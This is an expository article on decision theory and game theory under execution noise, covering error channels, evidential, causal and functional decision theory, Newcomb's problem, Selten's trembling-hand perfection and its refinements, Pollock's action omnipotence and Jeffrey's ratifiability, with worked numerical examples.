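# Decision theory when an agent may not do what it decides

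## The difference between a decision and the act that follows

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what each will lead to. The agent can be a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Most decision theorists treat choosing an action and performing it as one event, but an agent may not do what it chose. A worker might decide to press the left of two buttons and press the right one by mistake. In an example from *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018), a robot tries to move 3 units towards a wall and moves 3.042. The worker sees her mistake at once, but the robot doesn't detect its error and has to work with a belief about how far it has probably moved. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, points out that an agent may also be unable to perform the action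 it chooses, or even to try.

The decision, D, is the action that the agent's reasoning selects, and the performed act, A, is the action the agent actually does. D can also be a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Execution noise is any process that can make A differ from D. The error channel describes this noise by giving, for each d and a, the probability P(A = a | D = d) that the agent performs a after deciding on d. If the worker hits the wrong button one time in twenty, her channel gives probability 0.95 to the button she decided on and 0.05 to the other.

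Engineers use the same device. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, a paper on machines with noisy sensors and motors, define an "action-execution channel" from commanded to executed actions and average the rewards through it:

value of deciding on d = Σₐ P(A = a | D = d) × U(a)

If a worker's left button pays $10, the right one pays nothing, and the worker presses the wrong button 5% of the time, deciding on left is worth $9.50 and deciding on right is worth $0.50. In general, a slip rate of α in both directions multiplies the gap in value between two such decisions by 1 − 2α. This factor is also Yoon and Kim's measure of how distinguishable two commands remain after passing through the channel from decision to act. At α = 1/2, it no longer matters which button the worker decides on.

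With two buttons and a slip rate below one half, slips never change which decision is best, but with three buttons they can. Suppose one button pays $10 but sits beside a button that costs $1,000, while a third, well away from both, reliably pays $8. The best act is to press the $10 button. But with a 5% chance of hitting its neighbour, deciding to press it has an expected value of 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$40.50, so the best decision is to press the $8 button.

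That verdict reverses when the slip rate falls below about 0.2%, where the $10 button is the better decision again. Engineers usually treat the slip rate as a fixed property of the machine and plan around it. Game theorists often take an approach like Selten's trembling hand instead. They give each player a small probability of an unintended move (a tremble), let that probability go to zero, and keep the strategies that remain optimal as it shrinks. In the button example, the expected loss from slips then goes to zero too, so the agent aims for the $10.

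### Four kinds of execution noise

In the simplest case, slips are independent, meaning that the worker's finger misses for reasons unconnected with anything else that affects her payoff. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), a paper on repeated games, models slips this way for both players. Each player's intended action flips with a fixed probability ε, regardless of whether the other player's does. Both players then do what they intended with probability (1 − ε)², a given player alone slips with probability ε(1 − ε), and both slip with probability ε². At ε = 0.05, these probabilities are 90.25%, 4.75% and 0.25%.

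Other errors share a cause with something the agent cares about. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, observe that looking at cat pictures online can be a way to procrastinate and also evidence of bad air in the room. If stale air makes the worker clumsy and also gives her headaches, a wrong press is evidence that she will get a headache, even though it doesn't cause one. Because her slip rate varies with the air, a single rate no longer describes her situation, and the channel has to include the air quality as a hidden state S: P(A = a | D = d, S = s).

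Other people can foresee some errors. A supervisor who knows that the worker misses one press in twenty can allow for that on average. A supervisor who notices that the worker has left her glasses at home can guess that this particular press will go wrong, and can act on that guess before the worker presses. The second supervisor is a small-scale example of what is usually called a predictor, a being or program that forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast.

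Finally, an agent may add randomness on purpose. To keep an opponent guessing, it may follow a mixed strategy, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. To find out what its actions do, it may explore, taking every action now and then. Randomising also makes an act independent of its usual causes, which is why medical researchers assign treatments at random. For cases that involve a predictor, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add the condition that the predictor must not be able to foresee the random assignment. These kinds can overlap, since an agent may deliberately act on a coin flip whose result someone else can foresee.

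### Scoring acts and scoring decisions

Suppose that the payoff depends on the act and on a hidden state s that the act does not influence. The two main schools of decision theory differ over how much weight each hidden state should get. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news:

E[U | A = a] = Σₛ P(s | A = a) × U(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause:

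E[U | do(A = a)] = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The expression do(A = a), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting A to a from outside. In a causal diagram, this removes every arrow into A and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Everitt and colleagues attribute the whole disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory to the weights each gives to the possible hidden states. An evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about the hidden state and uses P(s | A = a), while a causal agent uses P(s). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both. FDT evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of the physical act, counting everything that depends on that output.

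Both formulas above score A, and this has a consequence for noise. One of the arrows that do(A = a) deletes is the arrow from D to A, and the error channel goes with it. A causal agent that scores its options in this way reckons as if whatever it picks will happen. To bring the slip back in, it has to intervene one step earlier, on the decision:

E[U | do(D = d)] = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ P(A = a | D = d, S = s) × U(a, s)

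An evidential agent can likewise condition on either the act, A = a, or the decision, D = d. A functional agent starts from the output of its decision procedure, which comes before the bodily act. Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary FDT agent, Fiona, reasons that if her procedure outputs one option, then "my body almost surely" carries it out, which leaves some chance that it doesn't.

### Newcomb's problem

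The standard example for distinguishing these theories is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and has left the box empty otherwise.

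| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent one-boxes because its expected payoff is $990,000 given that it takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. A CDT agent two-boxes because the probability that the box is full is the same under either intervention, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever that probability is. An FDT agent one-boxes because the prediction depends on what its procedure outputs.

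One-boxers argue that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, which Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing.

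Some recent work suggests that whether to take one box or two depends on how the predictor gets its accuracy. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues for two-boxing wherever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Neal holds that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that even a causal reasoner should then take one box, because it could not tell whether it was the simulation. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares the theories themselves by asking how a population would fare if a policy-maker taught everyone to follow one of them. With the payoffs above and a predictor accurate enough that EDT agents one-box, a CDT population ends up richer if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. Otherwise the EDT population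 does at least as well.

### Screening off

In the standard version, the predictor forecasts the agent's "choice", which can mean either the decision, D, or the act, A. If the agent may not do what it decides, it matters which of them the prediction tracks. The relevant idea is screening off, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that C screens off a correlation between two events when they are uncorrelated conditional on C.

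The worker decides which button to press and tells a colleague, who lights the lamp above that button. Then she presses. In a graph of this example, one arrow runs from the decision D to the lamp and another from D to the performed act A. If she was equally likely to decide on either button and slips 5% of the time, someone who sees only a press on the left can be 95% confident that the left lamp is on. Someone who already knows her decision knows which lamp is on, so seeing the press tells them nothing more about the lamps. In symbols, P(lamp | D, A) = P(lamp | D).

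This works because her slips are independent. If a power surge can both jolt her hand and switch the lamps, the surge is a second common cause. A wrong press is then evidence about the lamps even for someone who knows D.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem could be in the same position as the colleague. It has studied the agent's reasoning and forecasts D, the decision, with 99% accuracy, but it knows nothing about the agent's hand, which slips independently 5% of the time. If the agent decides on one box and its hand takes both, the million is still there with probability 0.99, so the agent can expect $991,000. Given the decision, the expected payoff is $990,050 for one-boxing and $10,950 for two-boxing. Given A, the act, and even odds beforehand on the two decisions, the figures are $941,000 and $60,000, because some agents' acts differ from their decisions. One-boxing has the higher expected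 payoff in both calculations. But for an agent that knows its own decision, whichever it was, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Richard Jeffrey's notion of a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once the agent supposes it has made it, relies on this separation of D from A.

### Acts of probability zero

An agent that is certain it will not perform a cannot compute the evidential formula's E[U | A = a], because the conditional probability P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y) is undefined when P(Y) is zero. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every act except the one it will take. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT skip such acts, so an agent certain of two-boxing two-boxes, whatever the payoffs. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to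 give every action some positive probability, and accept that the model then disagrees with the agent's own deterministic policy. Execution noise makes every ratio well defined by giving the agent a small chance of slipping into each act. But if the agent never decides on a, it performs a only by slipping, so P(slip | A = a) = 1 however small the slip rate. Anything that tends to accompany slips will then look like a consequence of a. Soares and Fallenstein call such correlations spurious, and the Cosmic Ray Problem depends on one of them.

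### Questions for each case

The worker's slip happens after the decision. A fault in the reasoning happens before it, so D itself is wrong, and the body carries it out faithfully. A deliberate coin toss is part of the policy the agent has chosen.

If an agent's errors in carrying out a decision aren't correlated with anything else that affects the payoff, the agent can evaluate the decision by averaging the payoffs of the acts that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. If the error shares a cause with the payoff, or a predictor can foresee it, this average leaves out the link between the error and the payoff.

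An agent may know its slip rate without knowing whether it has just slipped, like the robot near the wall. An opponent or a predictor may know more or less about these slips than the agent does.

What the agent aims for also depends on whether it evaluates the decision D or the act A. On the panel with the $1,000 penalty, an agent that evaluates acts aims for the $10 button, and an agent that evaluates decisions aims for the $8 button.

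## Selten's trembling hand

In a game, each player has to allow for the other players' slips as well as her own, and even a tiny chance of a slip can change what she should do. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten used this to solve a problem about plans that players never have to carry out.

The problem comes from the definition of Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard test for a stable outcome. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Each strategy is a complete plan covering every point at which the player might have to move, including points the game never reaches when everyone follows their plans. A foolish move planned for an unreached point doesn't lower that player's payoff, so it can be part of a Nash equilibrium, and other players may be choosing their moves because of it.

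Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it stays out, it earns nothing and the monopolist earns 300. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market, in which case the entrant earns 40 and the monopolist 50, or start a price war, in which case the entrant loses 10 and the monopolist earns nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the monopolist plans a price war and the firm stays out. But the threat is not credible, because once the firm had entered, the monopolist would earn more by sharing the market.

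In 1965 Selten had ruled out such threats by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that stands alone as a game of its own. Ten years later, Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, pointed out that this requirement, subgame perfection, misses some cases. Hillas and Kohlberg, in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, reproduce a three-player game from that paper. Player 1 hands the move to either player 2 or player 3. If player 2 gets it, he can end the game, which pays everyone 1, or pass the move to player 3. Player 3 then chooses Up or Down without knowing who passed her the move. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

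| | Player 3 chooses Up | Player 3 chooses Down |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 passed the move | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 passed the move | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 hands the move to player 3, who chooses Down, and player 2 plans to end the game if he ever gets the move. Player 2's plan is a bad one, because he could pass the move to player 3 instead and collect 4 rather than 1. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium, because player 3 can't tell whether player 2 has moved, so the part of the game that begins with player 2 isn't a subgame.

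Selten's remedy was to assume that players sometimes make mistakes, so that any point in the game can be reached. If player 1 sometimes hands the move to player 2 by mistake, player 2's plan affects his own payoff, and he earns more by passing the move on. Player 1 would then rather hand him the move deliberately, because doing so earns player 1 4 instead of 3, so the original equilibrium no longer holds.

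### Perturbed games and perfect equilibrium

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets out how Selten modelled these accidents. At each decision point a player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε. Some unspecified psychological mechanism then picks her action, choosing each available action c with a positive probability σ(c). Neither ε nor σ depends on what she intended, and slips at different points or by different players are independent. As an error channel, this is:

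P(A = c | D = d) = (1 − ε) × [1 if c = d, otherwise 0] + ε × σ(c)

A perturbed game is the original game with this noise added. Every action has a probability of at least εσ(c), so play has some chance of reaching every point in the game. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intended moves are the best available given everybody's slips. A perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that such equilibria approach as the slip probabilities go to zero. The strategies need to meet this condition for only one pattern of vanishing slips. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

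In this model, a player's chance of slipping at her current move never affects which action she should aim for. Deciding on d is worth (1 − ε)U(d) plus ε times the average payoff of a slip, and that average is the same for every d. The worker at the button panel did have to consider her own slips, because they landed next to whichever button she aimed at. In Selten's model, the only slips that can affect a player's choice are those made by other players or by herself at another move.

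A two-by-two game shows the effect of the other player's slips. Both players receive 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. But if player 2 intends B and slips to A with probability p, choosing A is worth p to player 1, while choosing B is worth nothing. A is therefore better for any p above zero, however small, so no perturbed game has an equilibrium in which the players intend B. Only the equilibrium in which both choose A is perfect.

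In this game A weakly dominates B: it never does worse than B and sometimes does better. In any two-player game with simultaneous choices, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Slips this small can change a player's choice only when the options would otherwise be tied. If B had paid player 1 even a cent more than A against an opponent who intends B, a small enough p would not have changed player 1's choice. In a game of Rasmusen's, breaking a tie rules out an outcome that looks harmless. Smith chooses In or Out, and after In, Jones chooses Up or Down. Smith earns the same from Out as from In followed by Up, but he does worse if Jones chooses Down. Jones prefers Up and will almost always choose it. Because Jones might slip, Smith stays out, although In followed by Up would have been at least as good for both of them.

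### When some slips are likelier than others

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed that perfect equilibrium can keep outcomes that seem no more reasonable than the ones it removes. His example, which Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, works through, adds a third action, C, to the two-by-two game. Both players always receive the same payoff:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
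|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Player 1 chooses C | −9 | −7 | −7 |

C is never better than B, so adding it gives neither player anything worth choosing. It does add another possible slip. Suppose again that player 2 intends B, and slips to A with probability p and to C with probability q. Player 1 can then expect:

value of A = p − 9q

value of B = −7q

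A is better for player 1 only if slips to A are more than twice as likely as slips to C (p > 2q). If each slip has a probability of 1%, A is worth −0.08 and B is worth −0.07, so player 1 should choose B. Shrinking both probabilities in proportion leaves the comparison unchanged, so both players choosing B is now a perfect equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Selten later proposed a version of perfection in which all mistakes are equally likely, and by this calculation both players choosing B would satisfy that version too.

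Myerson argued that players should expect worse mistakes to be rarer, because people take more care to avoid them. He called a set of strategies ε-proper if it gives every action a positive probability and, whenever action a gives a player a lower expected payoff than action b, she plays a at most ε times as often as b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero.

This removes the B equilibrium. When player 1 chooses B, player 2 loses almost nothing by slipping to A but about 7 by slipping to C, so q is at most εp. If ε is below one half, q is less than half of p, and player 1 should switch to A. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect.

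The condition is strong because it depends only on which mistake costs more, not on how much more. A mistake that costs $1.01 has to be vanishingly rare compared with one that costs $1. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, complain that Myerson's thought experiment doesn't justify this, and try to derive it from the players' choices. Van Damme suggested in 1987 that players pay to reduce their slip rates. On standard assumptions about those payments, costlier slips are less common than less costly ones, but still of the same order of magnitude.

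Both proposals suit mistakes that people can prevent by paying attention, but they are a poor fit for hardware faults, because a memory bit is no less likely to flip when more money depends on it.

### Slips in one's own later moves

A plan that takes several moves can go wrong at any of them. Selten treated each decision point as if it were controlled by a separate agent with the player's goals, and each agent slips independently. The way a choice is divided into steps therefore affects which slips are likely. *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games* (Hillas, 1996) discusses a game of van Damme's that shows this. Player 1 can choose Safe, Good or Bad. After Good or Bad, player 2 chooses Left or Right without seeing which one player 1 chose.

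| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bad | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses Safe because she expects player 2 to choose Right. Right makes sense for player 2 only if an accidental move by player 1 is more likely to be Bad than Good.

Suppose player 1 first decides whether to choose Good and, if not, then decides between Bad and Safe. One slip at the first step produces Good, one slip at the second produces Bad, and slips at the second step could well be more common. Now suppose that, with the same options and payoffs, she first decides whether to choose Safe and, if not, then decides between Good and Bad. If she fails to choose Safe by accident, she will pick Good, which gives her a higher payoff than Bad whatever player 2 does. Bad now requires two slips, so player 2 should choose Left, and the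 equilibrium disappears.

Splitting a player into separate agents also means she has to consider what her later agents will do. In *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, Blume and Meier (2019) describe a game in which player 1 can make a final choice herself or leave it to player 2. Both players get 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If player 1 expects to slip 2% of the time and player 2 to slip 1% of the time, her expected payoff is 0.98 if she keeps the choice and 0.99 if she hands it over. She hands it over, and still does so as both rates shrink towards zero, so handing over is part of a perfect equilibrium. But the plan of keeping the choice and then choosing correctly guarantees her 1 if she carries it out, and handing over can't do better. Whether she should keep the choice depends on whether she evaluates her plan as written or what she will probably do after adopting it.

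In *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, Mertens (1995) built a game in which the two ways of evaluating a plan have no equilibrium in common. Two players agree on how to settle a question but must vote on which of them will settle it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for himself, a coin toss picks who decides. The right decision gives both players 10. After a wrong decision, the player who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1.

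For a player who is sure of his own hand, the best plan is to vote for himself and decide correctly. That limits his exposure to the other player's mistakes, and no other plan ever does better. Suppose, though, that player 1 makes the wrong decision 2% of the time and player 2 does so 1% of the time. The table gives player 1's expected loss, compared with a payoff of 10:

| | Player 2 votes for player 1 | Player 2 votes for himself |
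|---|---|---|
| Player 1 votes for himself | 0.20 | 0.145 |
| Player 1 votes for player 2 | 0 | 0.09 |

Player 1 should vote for player 2 in both cases. One of the players must be at least as likely to slip as the other, and he does better by voting for his opponent. So in every perfect equilibrium, at least one player gives up the plan that would be best if he could rely on himself.

Mertens preferred quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme had introduced in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games* (1984), and wrote that it "seems in fact far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself." In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for everyone else's slips but assumes that she will carry out the rest of her own plan. Even if an earlier slip of her own has taken her off that plan, she expects to make no more. Under this concept, Player 1 keeps the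 final choice in Blume and Meier's game, and both players vote for themselves in Mertens's game. Van Damme also proved that a proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect no matter how the game divides its choices into steps.

Blume and Meier object that ignoring one's own slips leads to odd behaviour in one-player games. Suppose a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. If she might slip, waiting only adds a chance of getting 0, but quasi-perfection allows her to wait. They propose that each player count her own later slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's combined. She then takes the 1 immediately when she is alone, and keeps the final choice herself rather than trust player 2.

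Under this proposal, each player believes that she is far less likely to slip than the other. No single error channel can make both of them right. This is a serious problem if slip rates are measurable facts. For example, a surgeon whose hands shake more than a colleague's should let the colleague operate.

It matters less if the small probabilities describe how sure players are of one another. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish these two readings, and note that a player who is only unsure about others has no reason to doubt her own plans. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) showed that perfect and proper equilibrium don't require physical slips. In their account, a player has a main theory of what her opponent will do, and uses a second theory only to break ties under the first. In the two-by-two game, A and B tie if player 2 chooses B, and A is better if he doesn't.

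### Slips that happen together

Players who take their instructions from the same source can make correlated mistakes. Game theorists model a shared source as a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player her action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following her instruction when the others follow theirs. In one of Dán's examples, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers sports and the other the theatre. If they follow a coin toss that both can see, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 1.2 if they randomise independently in equilibrium.

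Myerson extended Selten's trembles to this setting in 1986 with a concept he called acceptable correlated equilibrium. Huang, Kline and Man (2025) trace what followed in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*. Myerson allowed several players to tremble together, but he made joint trembles vanishingly rare compared with trembles by fewer players, and his players did not learn of their own trembles. Dhillon and Mertens objected in 1996 that players could then hold beliefs about others' trembles that conflicted with their own information. In their alternative, trembles are independent, and each player judges her instruction assuming that she is not trembling herself.

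That assumption lets players disagree about who slipped. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, players 1 and 2 consider the same unexpected event. Each thinks it most likely that the other slipped, and they draw different conclusions about what player 3 is doing.

Huang and colleagues assume that the mediator makes the mistakes instead. A player who receives a wrong instruction decides to follow it and then does exactly what she decided, so the error enters before the decision. The players agree on how often the mediator errs and in what ways. A plan is a correlated perfect equilibrium if, for some pattern of vanishing mediator errors, each instruction the plan uses remains the best action for the player who receives it. Every perfect equilibrium is also a correlated perfect equilibrium, because a mediator's errors can imitate independent slips. But a mediator can also make errors that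 independent players almost never would.

Their main example is a three-player game of Myerson's. Player 3 can end the game, which pays players 1, 2 and 3 amounts of 3, 3 and 1, or continue it. At the same time, players 1 and 2 each choose x, y or z, which matters only if player 3 continues:

- If both choose x, the payoffs are 1, 1 and 2.
- If only one of them chooses x, that player gets 2 and everyone else gets nothing.
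- If neither chooses x, player 1 gets 3 if their letters match, player 2 gets 3 if they differ, and everyone else gets nothing.

In one plan, player 3 ends the game and the other two choose y. Under Myerson's definition, if player 3 continues by mistake, players 1 and 2 have almost certainly both chosen y as planned. Player 1 then wins, so player 2 should have chosen something else. Randomising between y and z doesn't solve this problem, because the two players would be dividing 3 between them, so at least one could expect no more than 1.5, while x would pay 2. Once both choose x, player 3 prefers to continue, because continuing pays 2 and ending the game pays 1. Myerson showed that this outcome, which pays the players 1, 1 and 2 respectively, is the only acceptable correlated equilibrium.

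The plan to end the game survives with a faulty mediator. Suppose the error of telling player 3 to continue, while correctly telling the others to choose y, has a relative weight of 3. Making that error and also telling player 1 to choose z has a weight of 7, and every other error has a weight of 1.

If player 3 continues and player 1 was told to play y, the probability that player 2 was also told to play y is 3/5, and y is as good for player 1 as any other move. If player 3 continues and player 2 was told to play y, the probability that player 1 was told to play z is 7/11, and y is as good for player 2 as any other move. Players 1 and 2 can both expect to win the same contest because each player's instruction is evidence about which error occurred. This is possible only because the mediator makes two errors at once more often than it makes the single one, which could easily happen with one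 faulty device but almost never with two people slipping independently.

### Mistakes or experiments

The slips in Selten's model are also independent over time, so a player's strange move is no evidence about what she will do next. Selten doubted in 1978 that people reason this way. He imagined a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. If slips are independent, a competitor who has watched the store start price wars in ten towns must treat them as ten unrelated accidents and enter the eleventh town. Van Damme describes later models that add a tiny chance that the store prefers to fight. Its past fights then become evidence about its future ones, and competitors stay out while many towns remain.

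Some unexpected moves may be deliberate. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Refinements* (2024), ignoring a player's past surprises makes sense if they were mistakes, but not if they were attempts to influence others.

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, interpret trembles as deliberate in another way. Their players don't know how others behave, so they try out actions to learn. These experiments look like trembles but are part of a player's policy, and how often she experiments depends on what she could gain from it.

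This gives Fudenberg and He a way to compare trembles between players, which Selten's and Myerson's definitions leave open. They call player i more compatible with an action than player j if the action is strictly best for i whenever it is at least as good as any other for j, given the same behaviour by everyone else. In a player-compatible equilibrium, i must be at least as likely as j to tremble onto that action. *Extended Proper Equilibrium*, by Paul Milgrom and Joshua Mollner, also compares players, but by how much their mistakes reduce their own payoffs. It requires a mistake that leaves one player's payoff unchanged to be more likely than a mistake that lowers another's.

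In Fudenberg and He's main example, people in two groups can pay to form links with members of the other group. Suppose each group has one member who pays $4 per link and one who pays $6, and everyone is inactive apart from occasional experiments. Being active is always more attractive to the $4 member, who must therefore experiment at least as often as the $6 member.

Suppose a link with a $4 member is worth $10 to the other party and a link with a $6 member is worth $3. An active partner is then worth at least $6.50 on average, so everyone should become active, and the equilibrium in which nobody forms links disappears. If the two values are swapped, frequent experiments by the $4 members can bring the average close to $3, and staying inactive remains an equilibrium. Perfect and proper equilibrium make the same predictions in both versions of the game because they don't restrict how one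 player's trembles compare with another's.

Fudenberg and He derive this ordering from models of learning. In one, players score each action based on their own experience with it, including the value of learning more, and take the action with the highest score. A player with lower costs tries Active for longer before giving up. The derivation covers games in which trying an action reveals everything relevant to its own payoff and nothing about other actions' payoffs. Fudenberg and He explain who experiments more, but they do not show that the other players would learn to respond to those experiments as their equilibrium predicts.

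## Jeffrey's ratifiable choices and the assumption of infallible action

Selten's players allow for slips, but the usual formulas for an agent choosing alone score each action on the assumption that the agent performs it. Pollock calls this assumption action omnipotence and objects that it is reasonable only for actions the agent is certain to perform once it chooses them.

In his main example, a man would enjoy going to a film more than staying home with a book. He can only get there by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the film averages only over what happens if he goes, so the possible strike doesn't affect that value, although it should affect his plans.

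One response is to apply the formula only to actions that nobody can fail to perform. Pollock looks for such actions and finds none, since even small bodily movements can fail. Suppose someone offers an agent $10 to wiggle her left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is currently paralysed. She should care how likely the paralysis is to wear off, but the expected value of wiggling the right finger leaves out this probability.

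Evaluating the decision instead of the act would bring back in the chance that the agent doesn't carry it out. Pollock rejects this because decisions have consequences of their own. His deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, even if she would be excited once he ran. He also points out that people often decide to do things and never get around to them. He might decide to go to the grocery store and then be distracted all afternoon. The chance of this lowers the expected value of deciding to go, but he says it has no bearing on whether he should go.

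This is hard to reconcile with the bus strike, which also makes the decision less likely to lead to the act. Perhaps the cases differ because a strike makes the trip impossible, whereas the distracted shopper could have gone. But if he knows he is easily distracted and needs food tonight, he has a good reason to order a delivery.

Trying is a better candidate. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, which is more than $10 if that chance is above 10%. But people can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn to ash can't do anything that would count as trying to paint it red. Even if the burning was a trick and the block is intact, she can't try, because she believes it is gone. And since every decision comes at least slightly before its action, an agent can never be certain that she will be able to try when the time comes.

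Pollock therefore proposes a different measure:

value of choosing A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)]

EV stands for expected value, and doing nothing means trying none of the options. The subtraction matters when the agent will receive something whatever she does. Suppose she gets $10 in any case. Option A would add $10, but she has only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Option B would add $1, and she is certain to be able to try it. Multiplying the totals by the chance of being able to try gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly ranks B first. Multiplying only what each option adds gives $5 for A and $1 for B, which correctly ranks A first.

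Pollock proves that this gives the same ranking as comparing the expected values of conditional policies of the form "attempt this action if an attempt turns out to be possible." He considers the problem separate from the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. But Richard Jeffrey had already used the gap between choosing an action and performing it to try to resolve that dispute.

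### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the evidential theory without causal notions. Newcomb's problem convinced him that the act with the best evidential value is not always the one to choose. In the second edition (1983), he added a requirement that he hoped would lead evidential agents to take both boxes. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his summary: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

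That person knows what she has decided. A choice is ratifiable if, on the supposition that she has finally made it, carrying it out looks at least as good as doing anything else. Sobel makes this precise by treating the decision as a separate event that comes before the act. In the notation used so far, a choice a is ratifiable when, for every alternative b:

E[U | D = a, A = a] ≥ E[U | D = a, A = b]

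The right-hand side is the expected payoff of an agent who decides on a and then does b. If slips are impossible, that combination has probability zero and the expectation is undefined, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of a slip is enough to define it. Jeffrey suggested that a stroke might prevent a prisoner from confessing after he had decided to, or a secret dose of a truth drug might make him confess after he had decided not to. Changing one's mind doesn't count as a slip, because D is the final decision.

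In the full procedure Joyce describes in *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the agent first discards every option that isn't ratifiable and then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

### Newcomb's problem with slips

Suppose again that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's decision with 99% accuracy and knows nothing about its slips. The expected payoffs are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
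|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take one box would do better by slipping and taking both, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. This calculation doesn't use the probability of a slip.

The decision screens off the act from the prediction, so an evidential agent that knows its decision gives each state the same weight whichever act it considers, as a causal agent does. Jeffrey could therefore hope to get the causal theorist's answer without mentioning causes.

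Now suppose that the predictor also foresees slips, and forecasts the act with 99% accuracy whatever the agent decided:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Decided on both boxes | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The verdicts are reversed, and only one-boxing is ratifiable.

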